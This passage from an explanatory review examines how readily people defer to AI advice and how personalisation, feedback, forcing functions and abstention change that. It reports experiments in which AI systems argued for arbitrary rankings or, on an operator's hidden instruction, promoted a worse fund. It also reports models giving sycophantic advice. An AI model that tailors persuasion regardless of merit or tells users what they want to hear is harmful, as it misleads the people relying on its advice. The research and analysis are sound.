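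The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Eight cases per person give a noisy measure, the AI was right on only four of them, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on the knowledge test. The experiment also showed everyone the same kind of chart, so it did not test whether matching explanations to personality would help, though it did not find the relationship that such matching depends on.

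Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested matching directly. Their 240 participants, all with some investing experience, ranked the shares of three unnamed drug companies, discussed the ranking with an AI, and then ranked the shares again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had chosen in advance, whatever the participant thought. In half of the conversations, the AI adapted its style to the participant's Big Five profile.

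Among people who received the matched style, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% of the others. The difference was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The matched style also did not move people detectably closer to the AI's ranking or make them like or trust the AI more. But participants hardly noticed the matching. They rated the AI's adaptation to their style 5.23 out of 7 with matching and 4.72 without. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of matching than against matching in general.

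### Tailoring the argument to the user's situation

Rahman and colleagues also varied whether the AI framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, but the AI could emphasise safety to someone who valued security. Participants noticed this much more, and it had a larger effect. Among people who heard tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who heard untailored ones. They also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

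The only rating that rose was how much they felt the AI had influenced them. They did not rate it as more correct, intelligent or trustworthy. People can therefore be moved by an argument even when they recognise that it was tailored to them and know that it has affected them.

A tailored argument seems to make people more likely to accept advice without making them better at judging it. The researchers chose each AI ranking without regard to its merits, and all six possible orders were defensible, so following the AI couldn't make anyone more or less accurate. If the same method raised acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, only people less accurate than the AI would gain.

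Tailoring did not detectably affect beginners and experienced investors differently. Whatever the AI's approach, less experienced investors changed their rankings more often (52.0% against 38.6%) and felt more influenced, but only the difference in felt influence remained significant after correction.

The kind of tailoring may explain why this result differs from that of the flood-barrier experiment, where an assistant that explained things through people's jobs and hobbies did not change more decisions. A person's values are relevant to which shares they should buy, but a comparison with their hobby gives them no new reason to change their mind about a flood barrier. In the UK trial of personal advice, where the conversations were about people's own lives, personalisation raised the share who reported following the advice only from 73.6% to 77.7%.

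Effects in a single conversation may also fade or reverse. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the person.

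On the first day, people with either personalised version reported being less willing to take the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had nothing stored yet, so its users can't have been reacting to information it held about them. The researchers point out that both personalised versions had instructions to tailor their replies, which may explain the difference. Willingness rose over the week in all three groups, and it rose faster among people whose chatbot had a profile of them. The estimates imply that about half of that group's initial gap remained on the fifth day.

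At the end of the week, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than people who had not. Those whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory. Most other changes over the week, such as feeling closer to the chatbot and finding it more competent, were just as large without personalisation. How people regard an assistant may therefore depend more on repeated use than on what it knows about them.

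### When adapting becomes agreeing

An assistant that adapts to win acceptance can end up changing its recommendation as well as its explanation, because the easiest way to get a reluctant user to follow advice is to recommend what they already want to do.

This would reduce Henry's gain from the advice. With standard advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, he and the AI agree from the start in 56% of cases. He switches to its answer in another 12%, so his decision matches its advice 68% of the time, and he gains 7.2 points in accuracy. If the assistant instead repeated Henry's own opinion in half of the cases where it would have disagreed, his decisions would match its advice 84% of the time, but his gain would fall by half, to 3.6 points. A company that measured success by how often users followed the advice would record this as a large improvement.

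Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy". Akbulut and colleagues summarise work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models gave more sycophantic personal advice than people did. In follow-up experiments, people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict became less willing to act for the other person's benefit, so the harm fell partly on someone who had never consulted the AI. The charity experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues suggests why users may not object, since people there found advisers who agreed with them less manipulative.

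However, people don't always prefer an adviser that reaches their own conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people from the US and UK filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell someone devoted to family to take the promotion because the money would support the children.

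Participants chose the last adviser 40% of the time when asked which one they would consult, about 8 points more often than the adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons. Random choice among the three advisers would have given each 33%, so the preference was modest. The questionnaire also predicted which option a person's values favoured, rather than which one the person would have chosen.

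The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and they moved towards the adviser that matched both their decisions and their reasons. The share who declined every adviser rose from 12% when the adviser would only be consulted to 38% when it would act on their behalf.

An assistant may therefore be able to disagree with users without driving them away if it argues from what they care about, which would preserve the disagreements people gain from. But Rahman and colleagues' participants moved towards an arbitrary ranking when the AI argued this way, so the method would work as well for bad advice as for good.

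## Can feedback, training or design change how readily people defer?

Designers could try to change how readily people defer instead of adapting to it. An intervention can make people follow advice more often or less often, or make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Whether following advice more or less often helps depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the person, while better discernment helps everyone. An experiment that uses only right advice or only wrong advice can't distinguish better discernment from a change in how often people follow advice.

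Each experiment in this section lasted a single session, so the results show that people treated advice differently for the rest of that session, but not that their general readiness to defer had changed.

### Telling people how good the adviser is

People may defer too much because they expect too much of the AI, and the simplest remedy is to tell them how accurate it is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* with 545 people in the US. Each participant read five transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was telling the truth. Participants guessed which one it was, then saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. A correct final answer could earn them $3.

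The researchers used guesses from GPT-4 and grouped the transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three out of five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. About half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

Telling participants how often the AI was right reduced their reliance on the weaker AIs but not on the best one. When the AI was right only 20% of the time, participants who didn't know this became significantly less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew relied on it less and avoided the loss. Whether or not participants knew the AI's accuracy, their own accuracy didn't improve when it was right 40% of the time and improved significantly when it was right 60% of the time.

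A simple model explains why disclosure made no difference with the best adviser. Suppose people copy the AI whenever they think it is more accurate than they are. Telling them its accuracy then changes their decision only if their own accuracy lies between the accuracy they expected of the AI and its actual accuracy. Someone who is right 40% of the time and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will copy it. Disclosure will stop them if the AI is right only 20% of the time, but will make no difference if it really is right 60% of the time. Disclosure could likewise make a reluctant person defer more if they had underestimated a good adviser.

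People also need to know how accurate they are. In Caplin and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, participants knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person, but the typical participant thought they were about as accurate as the AI. Disclosing the AI's accuracy can't correct people's mistakes about their own.

### Finding out that the adviser was wrong

People often have to learn from experience how accurate an AI is on the questions they ask, because nobody has measured it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The AI was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on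 the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers had picked questions students felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40% would have changed their answer by chance. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the right answers, and the AI persuaded 88–90% of them regardless of how often it had been right.

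The third experiment assigned feedback at random. This time the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who held full conversations with the AI gave up their right answer.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Students learned the right answers | Students didn't learn the right answers |
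|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, students relied much less on the AI that had been wrong, but they seem to have relied more on the one that had been right, and so were more likely to accept its first mistake. Students learned from feedback how far to trust the adviser in general, but not how to spot a particular error. This may still help them in ordinary use, because an adviser that is nearly always right will rarely make such an error.

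Students had some ability to judge the arguments themselves. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with students who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. When the AI gave only a one-line recommendation with no argument, whether it was right made no difference. People were worse at spotting bad advice when they were unsure of their own answer, which is when they most need help. Across all four experiments, a true answer was about 17 percentage points more persuasive than a false one among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who had been 50% confident.

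Students also failed to apply what they had noticed. In the second experiment, they judged that the AI that was always right made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally. In the first experiment, students who had watched the AI fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues did not pay students for accuracy, and people with money at stake might have been more careful. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people who had both a bonus and immediate feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers as people who had neither.

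Outside the laboratory, someone who follows advice about a pension may wait decades for the result, and even then won't know how the alternative would have turned out.

### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make people do something before they can accept advice, such as giving their own answer or checking the AI's reasoning. Researchers call these requirements cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and deliberate pauses interrupt snap judgments.

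*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, applied forcing functions to AI advice. They reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But there was a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. The forcing functions helped people with a high need for cognition the most.

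Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied forcing functions to longer AI output. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. One group reviewed the work without any prompt. A second had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A third had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth did both exercises. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the mistake.

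People who looked for assumptions overlooked the mistakes least often, and people who considered what might fail overlooked them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who had no prompt. People who did both exercises rated them as more helpful than the other groups rated theirs, although doing both had no detectable benefit.

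A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first, most likely because it counted wrong judgments instead of right ones. In it, looking for assumptions appeared to cut the odds of accurate feedback by more than half, compared with no prompt. But the analysis also reversed the ranking of all four groups, and it made the plans with mistakes look easier to judge than the sound ones, when people had in fact judged them less accurately. If it did count wrong judgments, looking for assumptions helped. It may even have improved discernment, because people in that group also rejected sound plans least often, though that difference could be due to chance.

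### Showing people how they use the AI

Some people don't notice how often they ask an AI for answers. In the fraction-practice experiment, Maier and colleagues showed some participants a short note after each exercise that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to pay attention to next time. The note did not tell them how much help to ask for. The assistant's answers were reliable, so the risk was that people would learn less, not that they would follow bad advice.

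The notes roughly halved the odds that a participant would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving each question on a later test without AI by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both effects are only just significant, and only because the researchers had planned one-sided tests. People who saw the notes scored 67% on the test, compared with 62% for people who had the assistant without the notes and 65% for people who practised without AI. At best, the notes seem to have prevented a small loss of learning.

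About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer with the notes (38%) as without them (39%), but the notes made people less likely to keep asking. After requesting one answer, people requested the next one 56% of the time if they saw the notes and 70% of the time if they didn't. The notes continued throughout the practice session, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would have lasted after they stopped.

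The researchers also tried awarding participants fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help. This made people less likely to use the assistant on any given exercise, but it did not significantly reduce requests for hints or complete answers, and it did not improve test scores.

The notes told people about their use of the AI, not about their own accuracy. People who saw the notes were no better at predicting their own test scores. The experiment therefore doesn't test Caplin and colleagues' estimate that removing miscalibration would nearly double the AI's equalising effect. Jones and colleagues showed people their own mistakes but revealed the AI's record at the same time, so the effects of the two kinds of feedback can't be separated. A direct test would tell a random half of participants only their own accuracy, then compare how much the two halves gained from advice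 on new questions.

### An adviser that sometimes declines to advise

People who think highly of their own judgment tend to reject good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, found that such people may accept more of it if the AI sometimes offers none.

In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI declined to advise on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers picked these two at random, but told participants that the AI offered advice when it judged its input would help. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often they accepted it.

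| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

An AI that sometimes declined reduced the gap in acceptance between people who rated themselves highly and everyone else from 35 percentage points to 15. Most of the change came from the people who rated themselves highly, and the small fall among everyone else could be due to chance. People's actual accuracy did not predict how they responded, so the effect depended on how skilled they thought they were.

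Having the AI sometimes withhold advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Among people who rated themselves highly and had first chosen a poor option, about 60% in each group accepted the advice early on. Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always received advice, but was 67% among those whose AI had sometimes given none.

The researchers suggest that confident people tire of weighing advice against their own judgment. People who rated themselves highly reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to advise than when it always did (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 points of the 15-point increase in acceptance. Another reason may be that the AI that always advised sometimes recommended switching from one good option to another, which gave people extra work for no benefit.

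All of the advice in Wolczynski and colleagues' study was sound, so accepting more of it could only help. They can't tell whether the same people would also have accepted more bad advice. A real system could reduce that risk by declining to give advice when it is unsure. In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, this helped the people most likely to follow wrong recommendations.

### Letting people adjust the advice

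People may also accept an algorithm's answer more readily if they can change it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even only slightly.

The simple model of errors shows why a small adjustment can be worthwhile. Carl, who has a typical error of 20, gives advice a weight of only 0.2. With an accurate adviser (typical error 10), his squared error is 260. If he agrees to use the adviser's estimate as long as he can move it up to 5 points towards his own, his squared error falls to about 87, assuming his errors and the adviser's are independent and follow bell curves. This is lower than the 100 he would get by copying the adviser exactly, because his adjustment adds a little of his own information.

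With the poor adviser (typical error 30), the same arrangement would raise his squared error from 292 to about 725. Being able to adjust the estimate makes Carl defer more, whether the adviser is good or poor.

### Do interventions narrow the gaps?

Forcing functions may widen the gaps between people, since they gave the most help to those who enjoy effortful thinking. They can also make people reject good advice. Suppose Irene enjoys effortful thinking and Jack doesn't, and each is right 60% of the time alone. Their AI adviser is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. Both normally accept 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, so the adviser raises each one's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points.

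Their employer now makes them check each recommendation before accepting it. Irene's acceptance of wrong advice falls to 20%, but Jack's falls only to 50%, and both now accept only 80% of right advice. Irene's gain rises to 23.2 points, while Jack's falls to 19.6. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same check would leave Irene 2.6 points worse off and Jack 3.5 points worse off.

Other interventions may not favour people who enjoy thinking. Maier and colleagues found no sign that the benefit of their notes depended on need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking), trust in AI or confidence. But the notes' overall effect was only just detectable with 558 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference between groups. People with a higher need for cognition also scored better on the test, so they would have stayed ahead even if everyone had benefited equally. In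 experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI persuaded people one standard deviation higher in need for cognition about 4 percentage points less often, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade.

Disclosing accuracy and declining to advise both require little extra thought, so they may be more likely to reach people like Jack. Declining to advise is also one of the few interventions that increased deference among people who had resisted good advice. In the age-guessing experiment, the people who missed out on the most help were less able and overconfident. Forcing them to stop and think could leave them worse off if they used the pause to talk themselves out of good advice.

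## Should an assistant adapt to a user's deference, or try to change it?

Kate has a mole that has changed shape. An AI adviser rightly recommends that she see a doctor about it, but she ignores the recommendation, as she does most AI advice. Luis asks a different AI adviser about his savings. It recommends a fund with needlessly high fees, and he buys it because he follows nearly all AI advice. A designer who wants both of them to gain could advise everyone in the same way, adapt the presentation to each person, teach people to judge when to defer, or encourage people to defer more where the adviser is clearly better than they are.

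| | Kate, who rejects good medical advice | Luis, who accepts bad financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advise everyone alike | She sees what everyone sees, and probably ignores it | He sees what everyone sees, and probably follows it |
| Adapt the presentation | She sees photographs and figures that she can check | He has to give his own answer, or read the case against the fund, before he can accept |
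| Teach people to judge | She learns how often people misjudge their own moles | He learns to compare fees and to ask who runs the adviser |
| Raise deference where the adviser is clearly better | The assistant presses her, or builds up her trust in it on medical questions | Nothing changes, as long as somebody has noticed that this adviser is not clearly better |

The options differ most in Kate's case, because her assistant can be confident that it is right. Luis is harder to help, because an honest assistant that knew the fund was bad would not recommend it. Any protection for him has to work when the assistant doesn't know the fund is bad, so it must apply either all the time or whenever the assistant is unsure.

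### The case for each answer

An assistant that advises everyone alike doesn't need to know anything about its users. People may also have reasons for their habits that a designer can't see. For example, a symptom checker may once have frightened Kate for nothing. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is a reason to argue with them but not to compel them, and on that view the decision about the mole is Kate's.

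However, no way of presenting advice is neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that the same is true of choices in general. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food first, and the order affects what people take. An assistant likewise has to show its recommendation before or after the user's own answer, and with or without evidence. A bare recommendation from a good adviser helps people like Luis more than people like Kate, and the difference grows as advisers improve. A defender of using one presentation for everyone can reply that it could suit both. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the schedule of advice designed for people who follow advice too readily seemed to serve everyone else just as well. But that schedule held back exactly the recommendations that were wrong, which no real assistant can do.

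A good doctor adapts the presentation for a patient who wants to see studies and another who wants a plain answer. In the same way, Kate and Luis would get the same recommendation, each in a form they can use. The worry is that a system that learns what persuades each person can persuade them of anything. When Rahman and colleagues' AI tailored its arguments to people's values, those people moved towards a ranking of shares that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. A designer could let the assistant vary the amount of evidence, the counterarguments and the order of events, which make advice easier to check, but not flattery or urgency, which only make it easier to accept. If Kate never opens the evidence, this would leave the assistant few ways to influence her.

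Teaching people when to defer would still help them when they change advisers. If Luis learned this, he would be safer taking advice from both his bank's chatbot and his brother-in-law. But each experiment on such interventions lasted a single session, and making people think before accepting advice gave the most help to those who already enjoy thinking. Knowing the subject isn't enough either. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues at the University of Bayreuth, one group of investors chose the better fund 88% of the time on their own, but only 48% of the time after a chatbot argued for the worse one. Supporters of teaching can answer that knowing about funds and knowing when to defer are different skills. Anyone can learn in a minute to ask a second adviser with nothing to sell. It is unclear whether Luis would remember to do so while a persuasive chatbot was talking to him.

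Kate's mole is a good case for raising deference. If the adviser is right about 90% of moles and she is right about 60%, most of her disagreements with it are mistakes, and one of them could kill her. But the same adviser can be poor on another subject, and if Kate gets used to following AI advice, she may buy Luis's fund too. Nobody yet knows how far deference on one task carries over to others. Somebody also has to decide which advisers are clearly better, and the company selling one is a poor judge. Supporters can meet these objections by proposing to raise reliance on only one adviser, for one kind of question, on the strength of independently measured results, and to stop if the results get worse. With those limits, raising deference is close to teaching people when to defer.

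### Evidence, habit and manipulation

Kate may be readier to follow the adviser if she is told that it detects 95% of melanomas, or if it has a soothing voice and a doctor's name. If she later heard that the detection rate had fallen to 60%, the trust that came from the figure would fall too, but the trust that came from the voice might not. This suggests testing any attempt to change how readily people defer by asking whether its effect would disappear if the facts behind it changed.

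In a study by Wolczynski and colleagues, confident people accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give it, but perhaps partly because they wrongly believed that the AI chose when to stay silent. An assistant that really did stay silent when unsure could earn the same trust without relying on a false belief.

There is no sharp line between deferring because of evidence and deferring out of habit. Someone who has received 100 good recommendations may stop checking without ever deciding to, so even an honest adviser that gives good advice can make a user more willing to defer. The designer can control whether the user gets new evidence when the adviser changes.

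Philosophers disagree about when influence becomes manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On this view, an assistant that openly adapts to Luis is less troubling than one that does so without telling him. But participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments, felt its influence, and were swayed anyway, so being open about influence does not make it weak.

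Moti Gorin, in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), argues that people can manipulate others through reasons, including good ones. On this kind of account, the problem is that the manipulator picks whatever reasons produce the desired result. The Bayreuth chatbot fits this description. It was right to discuss costs, but it would have argued for either fund. By Gorin's standard, it manipulated even the investors it steered to the better fund, who ended up with more money.

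Paternalism is a separate worry, because it can be open and well meant. Seana Shiffrin, in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), describes it as substituting one's own judgment for another person's, on a matter within that person's control, because one thinks one's own is better. Hiding an uncertain recommendation from Luis because he might follow it too readily fits this description, while showing Kate more evidence does not. The assistant could avoid most of the problem by telling Luis that it has a guess but is not confident in it, and letting him ask for it.

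### Does consent settle the matter?

Kate could give the assistant permission in advance to press her if she ignores medical advice twice. The assistant would then be carrying out her judgment rather than replacing it, especially if the permission covered only medical questions and she could withdraw it at any time.

Luis's consent is worth less because someone who accepts nearly everything an assistant recommends will probably accept the settings it recommends too. His consent would then be a result of his deference. He may also misunderstand what he is agreeing to, like the many young adults in the FCA's survey who thought that regulation covered AI-generated financial information. A company could reduce the problem by asking him outside any conversation about money, without recommending an option, and asking again after a few months.

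A control that users set themselves, such as a slider for how firmly the assistant should disagree, has a different weakness, because people would set it according to how good they think they are. Most people in the age-guessing experiment were overconfident, and the overconfident were the ones who rejected help they needed. They would probably set the assistant to disagree less. The control would protect their autonomy but preserve the gap in what people gain.

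### Can an AI be an authority?

Asking whether to raise Kate's deference assumes that she ought to defer. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) gives the best-known account of when someone should. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate for a person if they would better act on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directions than by deciding for themselves. Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this account to beliefs. In both accounts, the authority's word replaces the person's own reasons rather than being added to them.

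Deferring completely means giving advice a weight of 1. Under the simple model of errors, this is best only when the adviser is nearly perfect, or when the person's errors overlap so much with the adviser's that their own view adds nothing. Kate's opinion of her mole may well add nothing, but her knowledge of how long she has had it is still useful.

Jennifer Lackey raises a more serious objection in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). Someone who has set aside their own reasons has no way to notice that the expert is abusing their trust. Luis is in this position. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine add, in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), that AI systems cannot be genuine experts because expertise requires understanding. That matters less to Kate, because she can sensibly rely on a tool that understands nothing, such as a thermometer.

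Raz also holds that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. Whom to marry is an obvious example, unlike the dose of an antibiotic. Medical decisions often involve both kinds of matter. If Kate refuses a treatment because she misjudges the risk, better evidence or more deference could help her. If she refuses because she cares more about its side effects than most people do, her refusal is not a mistake, and an assistant would be wrong to count it as underreliance.

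### Who controls the adviser?

The Bayreuth experiment, published in August 2026, shows that much depends on who instructs an adviser. Greubel and colleagues had investors decide how much of 100 units of income to put into an index fund in each of six periods. The investors then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase and 3%. The first fund was better for anyone investing up to 66 units a period, and the second for anyone investing more. Someone investing all 100 units would end up with about 2% more in the better fund, whatever the market did, so neither taste nor attitude to risk could justify choosing the worse one.

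The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model that identified the better fund 99% of the time when asked neutrally. In the experiment, the researchers instructed it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, and did not tell the investors. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. That rose to 87% when the chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. People who reported working as financial advisers, and who earned a commission for success, had almost as large an effect when they promoted the worse fund (38% of investors chose the better one), but that part of the experiment was small.

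The average conceals two very different groups:

| Share choosing the better fund | Investing 67 units or more | Investing 66 units or less |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 87.7% | 28.1% |
| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 95.0% | 74.4% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 48.4% | 15.8% |

Investors who did well alone had little to gain from a chatbot's advice and much to lose, so they would need it to promote the better fund about 84% of the time to break even. Investors who did badly alone would gain if it did so more than about 21% of the time. Those who did badly were not necessarily poor investors in general, because many people may have picked the lower percentage fee, which was right for large investments and wrong for small ones.

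Disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not tell investors which fund would earn the bank its bonus, so a warning that named the fund might have worked better. Investors also did not clearly notice bad advice afterwards. Their average satisfaction was 4.08 out of 5 when the chatbot promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one.

These results weaken the case for encouraging people to defer more to any adviser whose operator has something to sell. A campaign that made Kate trust medical AI would help her only as long as nobody paid the AI's operator to have it recommend a particular clinic.

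The law offers Luis some protection. Greubel and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but not whose interests it serves. Under EU investment law, however, a firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund based on a client's circumstances generally has to act in that client's best interests, as a human adviser would. The researchers propose that firms also screen out any product that is never better than an available equivalent and sometimes worse, unless they can document a reason specific to the client. This would protect Luis without changing or profiling him.

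### What developers ask of their assistants

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the rules it wants its models to follow. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the document would be based on five values. One of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

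Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to Kate. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", which is very close to Shiffrin's definition. The model may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So it should tell Kate plainly that ignoring the mole is risky, then leave the choice to her. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

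OpenAI allows its models to adapt to users. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the models can use past conversations and memories, and that their style should follow what people prefer. But a user who wants the model to take a particular side has to ask, and the model should not infer this from what it thinks the user wants to hear. In effect, OpenAI lets its models adapt how they present a recommendation but not the recommendation itself. Mowshowitz adds that the model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where possible, which makes conversation more pleasant but the adaptation harder to notice.

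The rules protect users less when another company runs the assistant. An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), ranks instructions from businesses that build on OpenAI's models above those from users, so a bank's instructions to its chatbot outrank a customer's. It bars everyone from using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that this part has not changed. But OpenAI encourages, and does not require, outside developers to follow some of its other commitments, such as openness about the rules behind a model's behaviour.

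OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests how well models keep to their developers' rules, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though the rules prohibited sycophancy. The Bayreuth chatbot, also an OpenAI model, argued for the worse fund when the researchers instructed it to.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. A model with good judgment might handle Kate's case better than any rule OpenAI could write in advance, but users would find it harder to predict how strongly it would press them.

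### Equal advice or equal gains?

Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguishes giving people equal treatment from treating them as equals. If a parent has one dose of medicine and must choose between a dying child and a slightly ill one, tossing a coin gives the children equal treatment but does not treat them as equals. An assistant that gives Kate and Luis identical advice also gives them equal treatment, but it may show less concern for whichever of them the format suits badly.

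In the example of Grace and Henry, when the AI is right 80% of the time, adapting its advice reduces the difference between their gains from 13 percentage points to about 4 and makes both of them better off. When the AI is right 95% of the time, adapting to Henry alone would still leave Grace 10 points ahead. Adapting to both would narrow the difference to 5.5 points, but only by making Grace worse off, with no benefit to Henry. Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) discusses this problem as the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, a change that benefits nobody would count as an improvement in one respect. A designer who cares about people's results and not the gap itself would, in the 95% case, adapt the advice only for Henry.

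Adaptation also needs a profile of each user, and profiles will sometimes be wrong. Even the 92% accuracy that Swaroop and colleagues achieved with two probes would misclassify 80,000 people in every million. Signs that are easier to collect would do worse. Religious believers were only somewhat more likely than others to follow personal advice in the UK trial, so an assistant that restrained only believers' deference would misjudge many people. It would also treat people differently because of their religion, which EU data protection law classes among the most sensitive kinds of personal information.

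Even an accurate profile of a user's deference is risky, because a dishonest seller would want a list of people who readily follow advice. As a safeguard, the assistant could observe how a user responds during a conversation and then forget it. The assistant might lose little by forgetting, since a habit of deferring reliably lasts for a session but perhaps not much longer.

### When everybody asks the same system

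The arguments so far concern one person at a time, but when millions of people defer to the same system, they also make the same mistakes. Suppose a committee of 21 people answers yes-or-no questions, and each member is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote will be right about 97% of the time. If an AI adviser is right 90% of the time and every member copies it, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls to 90%. If the members voted before seeing the AI's answer, their majority would still be right about 97% of the time, and they could then treat the AI as one more opinion.

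People's errors are rarely independent, though. Among the Bayreuth investors who put in 66 units or less, 72% chose the worse fund without advice, probably because many of them used the same shortcut. A majority vote among 21 such people would almost always be wrong. A single good adviser would correct their shared mistake, so the committee example applies only where people's own errors vary.

Mass deference also concentrates power in whoever controls the assistant. One instruction to the Bayreuth chatbot changed the share of investors choosing the better fund by 53 percentage points. Among a million investors, a change that large would affect more than half a million decisions. Bank of America reported that its virtual assistant, Erica, had already served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, although Erica gives predefined responses and is not generative AI.

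In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI's leaders argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition makes it harder for one operator to steer everybody, but it would reduce shared errors only if the competing systems made mistakes on different questions, and they may not. Most of the nine AI models in the King's Business School comparison recommended safer portfolios than human professionals did, so a cautious investor who checked one model's advice against another's could easily mistake a shared bias for confirmation.
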